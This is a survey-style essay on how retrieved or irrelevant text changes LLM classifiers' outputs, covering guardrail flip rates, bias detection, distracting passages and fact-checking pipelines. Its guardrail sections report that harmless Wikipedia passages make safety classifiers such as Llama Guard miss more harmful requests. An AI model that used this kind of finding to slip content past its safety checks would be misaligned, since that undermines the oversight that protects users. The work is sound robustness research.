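Nobody has to know the right labels to calculate a flip rate, so a test can cover thousands of unlabelled inputs. But a low flip rate doesn't make a classifier accurate, since one that calls everything safe never flips. If there are only two possible labels, every flip is either helpful or harmful. When a share r of the flips is harmful, accuracy falls by

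$$\text{flip rate}\times(2r-1)$$

A flip rate of 10% therefore costs four percentage points if 70% of the flips are harmful, and nothing if half of them are.

The effect also depends on what the added text is about. Suppose a program adds one passage to the customer's message about a double charge. A passage about glaciers is random text. A history of subscription pricing is related but doesn't help choose between Billing and Cancellation. An old memo about staff who filed double charges under Cancellation seems to settle the choice, but the company's rule puts double charges under Billing. A retriever would rarely return the glacier passage but could easily return the history or the memo.

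### Guardrails and Wikipedia passages

A guardrail is a classifier that labels a user's request or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe. If the chatbot uses retrieval, its prompt also contains retrieved passages, which the guardrail may see. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless passages changes the guardrail's label.

They collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven public benchmarks and used keyword search to find five Wikipedia passages for each. Three of the five guardrails were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained for this job. The other two were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, general open models from OpenAI that received the same safety instructions. In the input checks, each guardrail judged the request with and without the passages. For the output checks, eight language models wrote 54,179 responses, and each guardrail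 judged every response twice, once with the request alone and once with the request and its passages.

| | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Lowest and highest guardrail | 3% and 24% | 5% and 15% |
| Average harmful share of flips | 72% | 64% (150 flips labelled by hand) |

The 72% figure understates the damage on input checks because it weights each guardrail equally. Llama Guard 4 had both the highest flip rate (24%) and the highest share of harmful flips (about 90%). Averaged over the five guardrails, the share of harmful requests they missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. With a flip rate of 10.9%, this implies that about 83% of all flips were harmful.

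The 64% is less certain because it is based on only 30 flips per guardrail. The figures for individual guardrails range from 33% for Llama Guard 3, whose sampled flips were mostly corrections, to 80% for Llama Guard 4.

A guardrail that is stable on one kind of check may be unstable on the other. For example, gpt-oss-20B had the second-lowest flip rate on input checks but the highest on output checks. Flip rates on output checks also depended on which model wrote the responses. Two of the Llama Guards had their lowest flip rates on responses from Gemma-7B, while gpt-oss-20B had its highest. She and colleagues don't have an explanation for this, so an operator who changes the chatbot's model probably needs to test the guardrail again.

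### More passages, and random ones

Adding just one passage was enough to cause most of the flips. On output checks, gpt-oss-20B's flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other guardrails' rates rose only slightly with more passages. On input checks, the number of passages hardly affected the flip rates of three of the five guardrails.

However, an operator who looked only at the flip rate would miss that a larger share of the flips became harmful as passages were added. Between one passage and ten, the harmful share on input checks rose from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4 and from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3. With one passage, these two guardrails' helpful and harmful flips almost cancelled out, so most of their loss of accuracy came from the passages added after the first.

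The passages may not have caused all the flips either. Each augmented request also contained the standard instruction to answer with the help of the documents, and She and colleagues did not test that instruction without a passage. Such wording can affect answers. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that irrelevant text usually changed more answers when the prompt presented it as possibly related to the image.

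She and her colleagues also replaced the retrieved passages with five random ones from Wikipedia. On output checks, this lowered the flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for every guardrail except gpt-oss-120B. On input checks, it lowered the rate for three guardrails but raised it for Llama Guard 4 and, slightly, for Llama Guard 2. Related text therefore caused somewhat more flips overall, but most of the flips occurred with random text too. Retrieving passages by embedding instead of shared words lowered most flip rates, but not close to zero.

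### Harmless requests

The main test can't show whether the passages confused the guardrails or made them more lenient, because every request in it was harmful. She et al. repeated it with 1,569 harmless requests. The average flip rate on input checks was about 14%, but only 33% of those flips turned a correct judgment into a wrong one, so the passages made the guardrails more accurate on these requests.

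Both results are consistent with the guardrails answering "safe" more often, which would make them miss more harmful requests and raise fewer false alarms. She et al. suggest that the guardrails associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or that they default to "safe" when a longer input makes them less certain. They tested neither idea. The image models in *When Irrelevant Text Matters* also shifted mostly in one direction, answering "yes" less often when the prompt contained irrelevant text.

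This explanation fits output checks less well. She and colleagues labelled 200 flips by hand, and 46.5% of them went from "safe" to "unsafe". Fifty of the 200 came from harmless requests, and 62% of those 50 made the verdict worse, so the passages did not improve output checks on harmless requests, although they had improved input checks.

The gain on harmless requests is probably larger than a company would see in practice. The requests came from two benchmarks of innocent questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and guardrails often flag these by mistake. Most real requests look harmless, so a guardrail would already label them correctly and adding passages would fix few errors.

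These experiments also differ from systems such as Class-RAG, which retrieve labelled examples to help the classifier. Here the passages were meant for the chatbot and were only incidentally part of the guardrail's input, so the flip rates don't measure how much a classifier's own retrieval step would harm its performance. An operator could avoid the problem on input checks by giving the guardrail only the user's request, but it would then miss anything harmful in the retrieved documents.

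### More reasoning and a warning

She and her colleagues tried two general remedies. The first was to let the gpt-oss models reason for longer before giving a verdict. For gpt-oss-120B, this lowered the flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on input checks and 1.5 on output checks. The harmful share of its input flips also fell, by 15.6% on average, but harmful flips still outnumbered helpful ones. The smaller model often ran out of tokens while reasoning, and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. A guardrail has to check every message quickly, so long reasoning would be hard to justify for such a small gain.

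The second remedy was a prompt that warned the guardrail about retrieved passages and told it to ignore them. The warning lowered the flip rate for all five guardrails on output checks, but for only three on input checks. It also raised the harmful share of input flips for four of the five, including some that flipped less often. The researchers tried only one revised prompt for each kind of check, so other wording might work better.

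### Random examples in bias detection

Labelled examples can be irrelevant too. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, combined twelve collections of English texts, 46,781 in all, and asked models which groups of people each text was biased against. The nine possible labels included gender, race, religion and age, and a text could have several. Every prompt contained a written policy. Some prompts also contained five or ten labelled texts, either random ones or the ones most similar to the input. The table shows macro-F1 over the nine labels for five models from 2024:

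| Model | No examples | 5 random | 10 random | 5 retrieved | 10 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 38.7 | 33.4 | 30.8 | 46.2 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0 | 33.7 | 33.4 | 44.6 | 46.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 50.0 | 51.2 | 52.8 | 73.4 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 37.9 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 60.4 | 63.0 |

Retrieved examples helped every model, and ten usually helped a little more than five. Ten random examples were worse than five for every model except GLM-4-9B. Majumdar and colleagues overlook that exception when they say that more random examples consistently worsened the results. Some declines in macro-F1 are small enough to be sampling error, but F1 calculated over all labels together fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points for the same four models, which is too large a drop to be chance.

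Random examples were still better than none for the three models that did best with retrieval, as they sometimes were for political texts. The first five random examples presumably convey most of what unrelated examples can about the labels and answer format, while the next five mainly lengthen the prompt. The comparison with retrieval is imperfect because the researchers balanced the random examples between biased and unbiased texts but didn't balance the retrieved ones.

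Majumdar and colleagues also scored the simpler decision of whether a text was biased at all. The published error rates imply that about 74% of the test texts were biased, so calling every text biased would give an F1 of about 85. No model beat that score without examples or with random ones, though four came close without examples, at 82 to 84. With retrieved examples, every model except Llama Guard 3 beat it, scoring 87 to 89.

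### Text that seems to answer the question

Most research on misleading passages concerns question answering. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave small models questions together with a passage containing the answer, then added other passages. In one illustration, the question is about the colour of Napoleon's horse, and the added passage gives the colour of his first wife's horse. A similarity search would rank such a passage highly because the topic is almost the same.

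Adding one related passage of this kind lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56% to 43%, even though the passage with the answer remained right next to the question. Accuracy fell slightly further when the researchers chose the added passages with a second retriever trained to reject near misses, so better search did not remove the problem.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading an individual passage is. They gave a model a question q and a passage p that did not contain the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't help. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

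$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

A passage with a score below 0.2 counts as weakly distracting and one above 0.8 as strongly distracting. When the prompt also contained the right passage, a weakly distracting one lowered the accuracy of seven models by between 0.5 and 5.4 percentage points, and a strongly distracting one lowered it by about 6 to 11. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

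Passages written by a language model show what makes text distracting. Those that merely discussed a related topic had among the weakest effects. Passages that offered a wrong answer with a disclaimer, such as a claim that something "may" be true, had the strongest average effect of the four types tested. For example, one passage named the wrong film for a Willie Nelson song and explicitly called this a misconception, and a small model still gave that film as its answer. The models apparently noticed the candidate answer more than the words that withdrew it. (If a passage asserts a false answer outright, the problem becomes whether to trust the source at all, which Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) study in *When Context Misleads*.)

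Amiraz and colleagues also found that better retrieval pipelines returned more distracting passages. Among passages without the answer, those ranked near the top were the most distracting, and using a second model to reorder the results made the top ones even more so. This is presumably because a useless passage has to look very much like an answer to rank highly in a good search. Better retrieval still helps overall because it finds more useful passages, but the model has more trouble recognising the mistakes that remain.

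These findings should apply most directly to classifiers that use labelled examples. Every labelled example contains a possible answer, so similar texts with a different label, such as the Cancellation tickets in the double-charge prompt, resemble strongly distracting passages. But Wikipedia passages in a guardrail's prompt contain no "safe" or "unsafe" label for the model to copy, which may be why related passages did only slightly more harm than random ones in the guardrail experiments.

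The size of the losses may not carry over to classification either. Llama 2 answered only 11% of the questions correctly without any passage, so it depended heavily on the text in its prompt. A model that sorts reviews or support tickets can get most labels right without retrieved text. Amiraz and colleagues think their measure could apply to other tasks, but they tested only question answering.

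### Whether random text can help

*The Power of Noise* found that adding random passages sometimes made answers more accurate, by up to 35% in relative terms. The paper hypothesizes that the extra text might stop the model's attention from concentrating too narrowly, a failure known as entropy collapse.

A replication found a simpler cause. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect with the original settings, which cut every answer off after 15 tokens, told the model to use no more than five, and left out the formatting that chat models expect. They then used that formatting, allowed 100 tokens and removed the troublesome instructions. The table shows accuracy with and without 14 random passages:

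| Model | Original prompt, no random text | Original prompt, random text | Revised prompt, no random text | Revised prompt, random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

Llama 3 gained so much because, without random text, 73.6% of its outputs contained a blank line to fill in, or similar placeholder text, instead of an answer. With the revised prompt, random text slightly lowered every model's accuracy. Qwen2.5 still gained about two points with a different revised prompt, but there is no good reason to add random text to a prompt on purpose.

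The same mistake can occur in classification. If a program counts answers it can't read as wrong, added text can appear to improve the model's judgement when it has only fixed the format of the answers. Researchers can check for this by reporting invalid answers separately from wrong ones, both with and without the added text.

### Position, length and training

Models tend to neglect the middle of a prompt, so a misleading passage could do less harm there. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested this by moving a strongly distracting passage through a list of five. Its distracting effect on Qwen2.5-7B was 36 to 44% at the ends of the list and 28 to 34% in the middle. When they instead moved the useful passage among weakly distracting ones, accuracy changed by up to about four points.

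With real search results, though, the order hardly mattered. The researchers compared several arrangements of the top five results, including two based on the model's preferred positions, and none was significantly better than a random order. They attribute this to useful and misleading passages both tending to rank near the top, so an arrangement that favours one also favours the other. More than 60% of questions had at least one strongly distracting passage among the top ten results. The researchers did not test fact checking or any other classification task. Grouping labelled examples by label in long prompts caused a large loss, which suggests that order could matter more for such examples.

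Adding text to the input can lower accuracy even when the text isn't misleading. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information needed for a task and the question about it. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, which is close to classification because the model picks from fixed options. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat the relevant text word for word for 970 of 1,000 questions, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with the short input. The added length evidently made the model worse at using information it could still retrieve.

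Blank space had a smaller effect on two stronger models of the time. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o lost 1.0 percentage point on MMLU and Gemini lost 3.9. Claude 3.5 fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably failed to give usable answers rather than choosing wrong ones. Claude's results may also contain a copying error, because the table has identical rows for two of its other tasks.

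Prompt length probably does not explain most of the guardrail flips, because a single Wikipedia passage was enough to cause them. It may have contributed to the rest, since every passage had at least 1,000 characters and most requests with eight passages were too long for Llama Guard 2 to process. Length is a more serious concern for classifiers that put hundreds of examples or a long codebook into every prompt.

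A classifier may also be unstable because its training never included added text. She et al. raise this possibility for guardrails but did not retrain one to test it. Specialised safety training on short inputs can't be the whole explanation, because the two gpt-oss models had no such guardrail training and their classifications still flipped.

The closest test of the training explanation again comes from question answering. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 800 questions, each with five passages. When none of the passages in a test prompt contained the answer, the model's accuracy on one set of web questions was 21.4% before training, 20.7% after training with ordinary search results, and 35.0% after training with the most distracting passages the researchers could find. Training with retrieved text therefore helped only when the passages were highly distracting. A larger model,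 Llama-3.1-8B, also improved when no passage contained the answer, but when the right passage was present it sometimes did slightly worse than after training with ordinary search results, perhaps because it had learned to rely less on its prompt.

### Recent models

Newer models look much more robust when judged only by average accuracy. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put irrelevant text before benchmark questions and found that the overall accuracy of state-of-the-art models barely changed. Individual answers did change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Even meaningless words made of random characters changed the answers to a small fraction of questions. The instability depended on the kind of text and its length, how much computation the model used to answer, and the model's stage of development.

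The affected questions mostly differed from model to model. By contrast, Amiraz and colleagues found that the same passages tended to distract all the models they tested. The two results are compatible if meaningless text mainly changes decisions that were already close for a particular model, while a misleading passage suggests the same wrong answer to every model. In that case, a vote among several models would correct many of the flips caused by random text but few of those caused by a misleading passage. Neither group tested such a vote.

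## Studies that trace evidence through to the verdict

The labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" describe how a claim relates to the retrieved evidence, so a true claim can correctly receive "not enough information". When a model assigns the wrong label, the search may have missed the relevant evidence, or the model may have misread the evidence it had. Accuracy alone doesn't show which happened, so some researchers record which passages reach the prompt and follow them through to the verdict.

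### How true passages can mislead

A passage can be true and relevant and still not settle the claim. A retriever may return a traffic rule but miss the exception two paragraphs later, or return only one side of a dispute. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing its greenhouse gas emissions. Gross emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, and a model given only those figures could reasonably answer "supported". But carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. Annotators who also had the 2018 figure chose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence from the web, adds this label to the usual three.

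Other claims need a chain of facts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". The evidence is three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France.

| Passages in the prompt | What they establish | Correct label | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The founder is Mira | Not enough information | "Refuted", because nothing mentions France |
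| 1 and 2 | The founder was born in Alder | Not enough information | A guess about which country Alder is in |
| 2 and 3 | Mira was born in France | Not enough information | "Supported", by assuming that Mira founded Acme |
| 1, 2 and 3 | The founder was born in France | Supported | "Not enough information", because no single passage says so |

The third passage is hard to find because the only content word it shares with the claim is "France". A search for "Which country is Alder in?" would find it easily, but nobody can write that query before reading the second passage.

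Chains also make the ordinary hit rate misleading. If a search finds each passage with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore count a search as successful only if it finds a complete set of evidence. Some claims have several alternative sets, any one of which is enough. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the collection of these sets and P is the set of annotated passages that reached the prompt, then

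$$\text{complete}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A\subseteq P \text{ for some } A\in\mathcal{A}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

### Wrong verdicts on complete evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 293 claims from FEVER (100), AVeriTeC (100) and FEVER 2.0 (93), whose claims were written to be difficult for automated systems. Their main system searches once, by shared words and by embeddings, and puts up to eight passages in the prompt. The model gives a verdict and records whether each passage supports or refutes the claim. A program then applies validation rules, which can replace the verdict with "not enough information".

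The first experiment used tiny libraries made from evidence that human annotators had selected: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and between one and ten for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search would succeed with libraries this small, so the errors must mostly come from later steps. The prompt contained complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, including 56 for which the prompt contained complete evidence.

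Many of these errors were unnecessary abstentions. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted, and 33 of the 34 had complete evidence in the prompt. The model itself abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18, it gave a different verdict, but a validation rule changed it to "not enough information". The published counts for the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims imply that the system also chose the opposite verdict to the annotators' in 12 cases where it had complete evidence, compared with 11 abstentions.

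The model's abstentions suggest that it required more explicit proof than the annotators did. For example, when a passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, the model would not conclude that it wasn't a horror film, reasonably, since a film can be both. On four AVeriTeC claims, the evidence showed that the story came from a satirical or fabricated news source, and the model replied that this did not establish whether the event had happened. Claude proposed these explanations from the saved records and no one validated them independently, but the counts of 15 abstentions and 18 overturned verdicts come directly from the records.

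### Validation rules

The rules are meant to stop the system from giving a verdict that it can't back up with a passage. Three of them changed verdicts in this experiment:

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage must support the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Evidence must establish who said what, and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
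| Conflicting passages and a "conflicting" verdict must go together | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Altogether, the rules removed ten right verdicts and corrected five wrong ones. All the damage was on AVeriTeC, where they lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. Always answering "refuted" would have been right on 66 of those claims.

The second rule did the most harm, partly because a crude list of reporting words triggers it. The program sent the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" to review because it mistook "states" for a verb. This is a defect in one program, not an argument against validation in general, but anyone who looked only at the final labels would have blamed the model for being too cautious.

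Turning off the rules would have recovered only ten of the 18 overturned verdicts, because the other eight were already wrong. In five of those eight, the model's verdict contradicted its assessment of the passages. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them, and the model correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The first rule detected that no passage supported the claim, but it could only abstain. Deriving the verdict from the model's assessment of the passages would have given the right answer in all five cases.

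Larger models make the same kinds of error. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical passages to ten open models with between 9 and 122 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20B. Of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted, each model marked between 17 and 82 as "not enough information", and the 9B model marked the fewest. Eight of the ten sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own assessment of every passage. The researchers did not check whether the passages in this experiment were sufficient, so some abstentions may have been justified. The experiment also did not include the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

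### From 50 passages to 20 million

The second experiment kept the claims, the model and the search method but replaced the tiny libraries with full ones. For FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the new library was a copy of Wikipedia split into 20.8 million passages. For AVeriTeC, it was a large collection of archived web pages for each claim.

| Claims | Accuracy, small library | Accuracy, full library | Complete evidence in prompt, small | Complete evidence in prompt, full |
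|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | 65 of 66 | 54 of 66 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | 62 of 62 | 55 of 62 |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | 99 of 100 | 6 of 99 |

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all the loss was on the 65 that annotators had labelled "not enough information", where the number of correct answers fell from 49 to 14. In almost every error on these claims, the system answered "supported" or "refuted". Missing more evidence in the search does not explain the loss, because on the 128 Wikipedia claims labelled supported or refuted, the system was right on 101 with the small libraries and on 101 with the full one.

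The results with the small libraries hinted at this. Of the 65 claims, the system made only one error on the 39 for which the libraries held nothing on the subject, but 15 errors on the 26 for which they held sentences about a closely related claim. The full Wikipedia has pages on the subject of every claim, so the model always had something relevant to read. Related text seems to make a model more likely to answer when it should abstain, as distracting passages do in question answering. But the researchers did not check whether Wikipedia settles some of these claims. If it does, some of the annotators' labels are wrong.

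On AVeriTeC, by contrast, the system lost mostly on refuted claims, where correct verdicts fell from 42 of 66 to 20. The evidence was much harder to find. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cite a web page, only 39 had all their cited pages in the collection, and only six had all of them reach the prompt. The small libraries also held short answers written by annotators, while the full ones held raw text from web pages, so the 29-point loss cannot be attributed to library size alone.

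### Further searching

Searching again might help when the evidence is hard to find, and Pavlíček and colleagues tested several ways to do this. In one, the model reads the first results, identifies what is missing and writes a new query. In another, it plans up to three questions in advance. In a third, it acts as an agent and chooses its own searches, which took eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one.

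None of these methods recovered the lost accuracy. With the full libraries, the agent scored 4 points above a single search on FEVER, 5 below on FEVER 2.0 and 6 above on AVeriTeC, and all three differences could be due to chance. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points below the single search. The agent's prompts contained complete evidence less often than the single search's prompts, partly because the agent left out useful passages it had found. The two simpler methods completed the evidence for at most three more claims in each collection.

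A method built for chains such as the Acme example did worst. It finds the founder's name, checks it against a source and uses it in the next query. The researchers tested it only with the small libraries, where it lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points. Every intermediate answer had to be in a valid format, and they counted a claim as wrong if any step failed. A stronger model might manage these steps, so the result is weak evidence against the idea.

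Small differences between methods may also be noise, because the same prompt did not always produce the same verdict. When the researchers ran the single search again on the full libraries, at temperature zero, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed, although all but one of the prompts were identical. Loading the model only once reduced this variation. The simplest follow-up search then gained 1 to 4 points, correcting seven verdicts and making one correct verdict wrong. An exact McNemar test gives a probability of 0.07 for a split at least that uneven by chance, so even this gain is uncertain.

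The 293 claims had also been used during the system's development, which could have affected the comparisons in either direction. But the 714 further claims were new, and accuracy with a single search was similar on them.

### Claims about traffic law

*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that listens to a conversation, such as a traffic stop, and labels legal claims as supported, contradicted or not covered. The system is designed around the fact that a wrong abstention is usually less harmful than telling a driver that a true statement of the law is false. It runs on an ordinary desktop computer with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and a library of Florida and Texas statutes and summaries of federal court decisions.

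They call it a serious error when the system labels a supported claim as contradicted or a contradicted claim as supported. The table shows results for 141 claims that they had set aside for testing:

| Version | Accuracy | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, five rules in the prompt | 80.1% | 5 |
| No retrieval | 59.6% | 20 |
| Prompt asks directly for a verdict | 78.7% | 13 |
| One rule in the prompt | 74.5% | 13 |
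| Ten rules in the prompt | 85.1% | 10 |
| Short excerpts without the rest of the section | 75.9% | 15 |
| Correct rule always included | 85.8% | 7 |
| Larger model (Qwen2.5-14B) | 83.0% | 13 |

Retrieval reduced serious errors from 20 to 5, but only with the right prompt. The full system prompts the model to restate the claim as a plain rule, choose one of the retrieved rules, quote its deciding words, and say whether the restated claim and the chosen rule are the same, different or unrelated. A program then converts that comparison into the label. When the model was prompted directly for a verdict instead, its accuracy was almost the same, but it made 13 serious errors.

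Most of those 13 were true claims that the model labeled false, usually because they contained a word such as "can't" or "only". Suppose a driver says "you don't need a permit" and the law requires none. A model asked for a verdict has to answer "yes" to a negative statement, and it can easily get this backwards. Comparing two plain statements avoids the problem. It also avoids the mistake in the Labor Day example, because the model never writes the final label.

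The excerpts show the effect of a missing qualification. The prompt normally includes up to 220 words for each rule, so that the model can see definitions and conditions from elsewhere in the section. When it included only the 75-word excerpt that the search had matched, serious errors tripled, even though the search was the same and the excerpts quoted the law accurately.

The full system's caution led it to catch fewer false claims, 39 of 59, compared with 45 for the direct prompt and about 44 without retrieval. Of its 28 errors, 23 were abstentions, and 13 of those followed a search that had missed the deciding rule. Better search could therefore correct some of its abstentions, whereas almost none of those in the small-library experiment above resulted from missing evidence. Better search might not reduce the serious errors, since seven occurred even when the correct rule was always in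 the prompt. In one of the full system's errors, the model accepted the claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour while quoting a rule that sets it at 15.

Forcha and colleagues repeated the test on 148 claims about allergies, using official medical guidance as the library. Serious errors fell again, from 20 without retrieval to 5 with it. Many of the 20 errors were on true claims based on recent guidance, such as a 2023 change to the advice on flu vaccines for people with egg allergy. Short excerpts did no harm here, probably because each paragraph of the guidance makes sense on its own.

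The researchers wrote all the test claims themselves, and real speech is messier. The samples are also small. The direct prompt made eight more serious errors than the full system, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 1 to 15.

### Whether models notice missing evidence

Models have to recognise when the evidence does not settle a claim, and older ones were poor at this. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed sentences or phrases from evidence and asked people whether enough was left. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, small encoders from 2018 and 2019 that they had trained for fact-checking. People judged the evidence insufficient in 430 of 1,000 cases where all three models still gave a decisive verdict. The models detected 63% of missing dates but only 21% of missing adverbs and similar modifiers. For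 example, evidence that someone "revised" a screenplay does not establish that they "heavily revised" it, although the two sentences look alike.

Part of the problem is how researchers make training examples of insufficient evidence. The easiest way is to insert a fixed phrase meaning "no evidence", or a passage on another topic. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained three encoders on scientific claims with the fixed phrase. All three learned to spot the phrase perfectly, but never answered "not enough information" when the evidence was related but inconclusive. Training one of the encoders on a mixture of easy and hard examples raised its recall to 92% on 54 hard cases that people had checked.

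Qwen2.5-7B, prompted without any such training, recognised 96% of the same 54 cases. Its score was high partly because it overused the label, applying it to 45% of all claims when the true share was about 35%, and it found correspondingly few refuted claims. After fine-tuning on the fixed phrase alone, its recall on the hard cases fell to 1%, so careless training can remove an ability the model already had.

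Adding retrieved text can also make a model less likely to abstain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models answering questions with and without retrieved text. Retrieval lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate from 84% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop is an intended effect of retrieval, since the models also answered more questions correctly. But when the retrieved text was insufficient to answer the question, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

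The same models were right on 35 to 62% of questions even when the retrieved text was insufficient. Sometimes they answered from memory alone, and sometimes they could use memory to fill gaps in the text. When a question had only two possible answers, a guess could also be right. A correct label is therefore poor evidence that the retrieved text supported it, and a system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would lose many correct labels.

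Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024, but newer models still have trouble with incomplete evidence. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) examines questions whose answers depend on whether a list is complete. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and none of the listed titles contains it. If the list covers the whole conference, the answer is no. If it covers only the top 20 search results, or only the main track, the answer is unknown. Models from three families often treated partial lists as complete. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with unjustified "unknown" ones.

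Explicit instructions do not always prevent this mistake. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes a Qwen model that was given a table with one missing value and told that missing means unknown, not false. The model could have looked up the value with one permitted call, but it reasoned that it couldn't confirm the value, treated the candidate as unqualified and gave a firm answer. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) forbids the verdict "refuted" when the evidence only fails to mention something. This rule suits encyclopedia articles, but it would give the wrong answer when a paper is missing from a complete list of conference papers.

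Making a model more or less cautious is therefore unlikely to be enough. In the experiments by Pavlíček and colleagues, the same 9B model abstained on claims that the evidence settled and gave firm verdicts on claims that annotators thought the evidence left open. A stricter prompt might reduce the unwarranted verdicts but would probably increase the unnecessary abstentions.

Developers judged on ordinary accuracy have little reason to work on recognizing insufficient or conflicting evidence. In the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, only 4.2% of the 1,000 test claims were labeled "not enough evidence" and 1.7% "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", so a system that never used either label would lose at most 5.9 points of accuracy. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system scored above 0.1 on either class.

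The winning system in 2025 had an overall score of 33.2%. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 63% for the previous year's winner. The 2025 rules required open models that could run on a single graphics card in under a minute per claim, and the organisers had changed both the test claims and the way they scored evidence, so the lower score does not mean that fact-checking got worse. In both years, a correct verdict earned credit only if the system had also retrieved adequate evidence.

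### Leaked fact-checks

Retrieval can also make a fact-checking system look better than it is. Most real claims in research collections come from the websites of professional fact-checkers, so a web search may return the published fact-check or a news story about it. The model then only has to copy the verdict, which it cannot do for a new claim that no one has checked.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, looked for leaked evidence in MultiFC, a large collection of real claims with search results as evidence. In an automatic search, 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims had evidence that appeared to come from a fact-check or to report its verdict. The researchers then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks in 32. Allowing for a few false alarms in the automatic search, more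 than three-quarters of the false or misleading claims probably had leaked evidence.

Leaks made a large difference to accuracy. A BERT model trained on claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact gave the right verdict for 59% of the test claims with leaked evidence and 26% of those without. Differences between the two groups of claims could explain some of that gap, but leaks also affected accuracy when the researchers tested the same claims with leaked and unleaked evidence. A newer model than BERT could copy a published verdict just as easily.

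A harder problem than leaks is that evidence directly contradicting a false claim often doesn't exist. One claim held that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. No reliable source had reported that the sharks would be safe, because nobody had reason to. Fact-checkers rejected the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used an oil from shark livers. Of 75 false claims that Glockner and colleagues analysed, fact-checkers had refuted only 20 with direct counter-evidence. For 49 of the 75, they relied on knowing the claim's source or the reasoning behind it.

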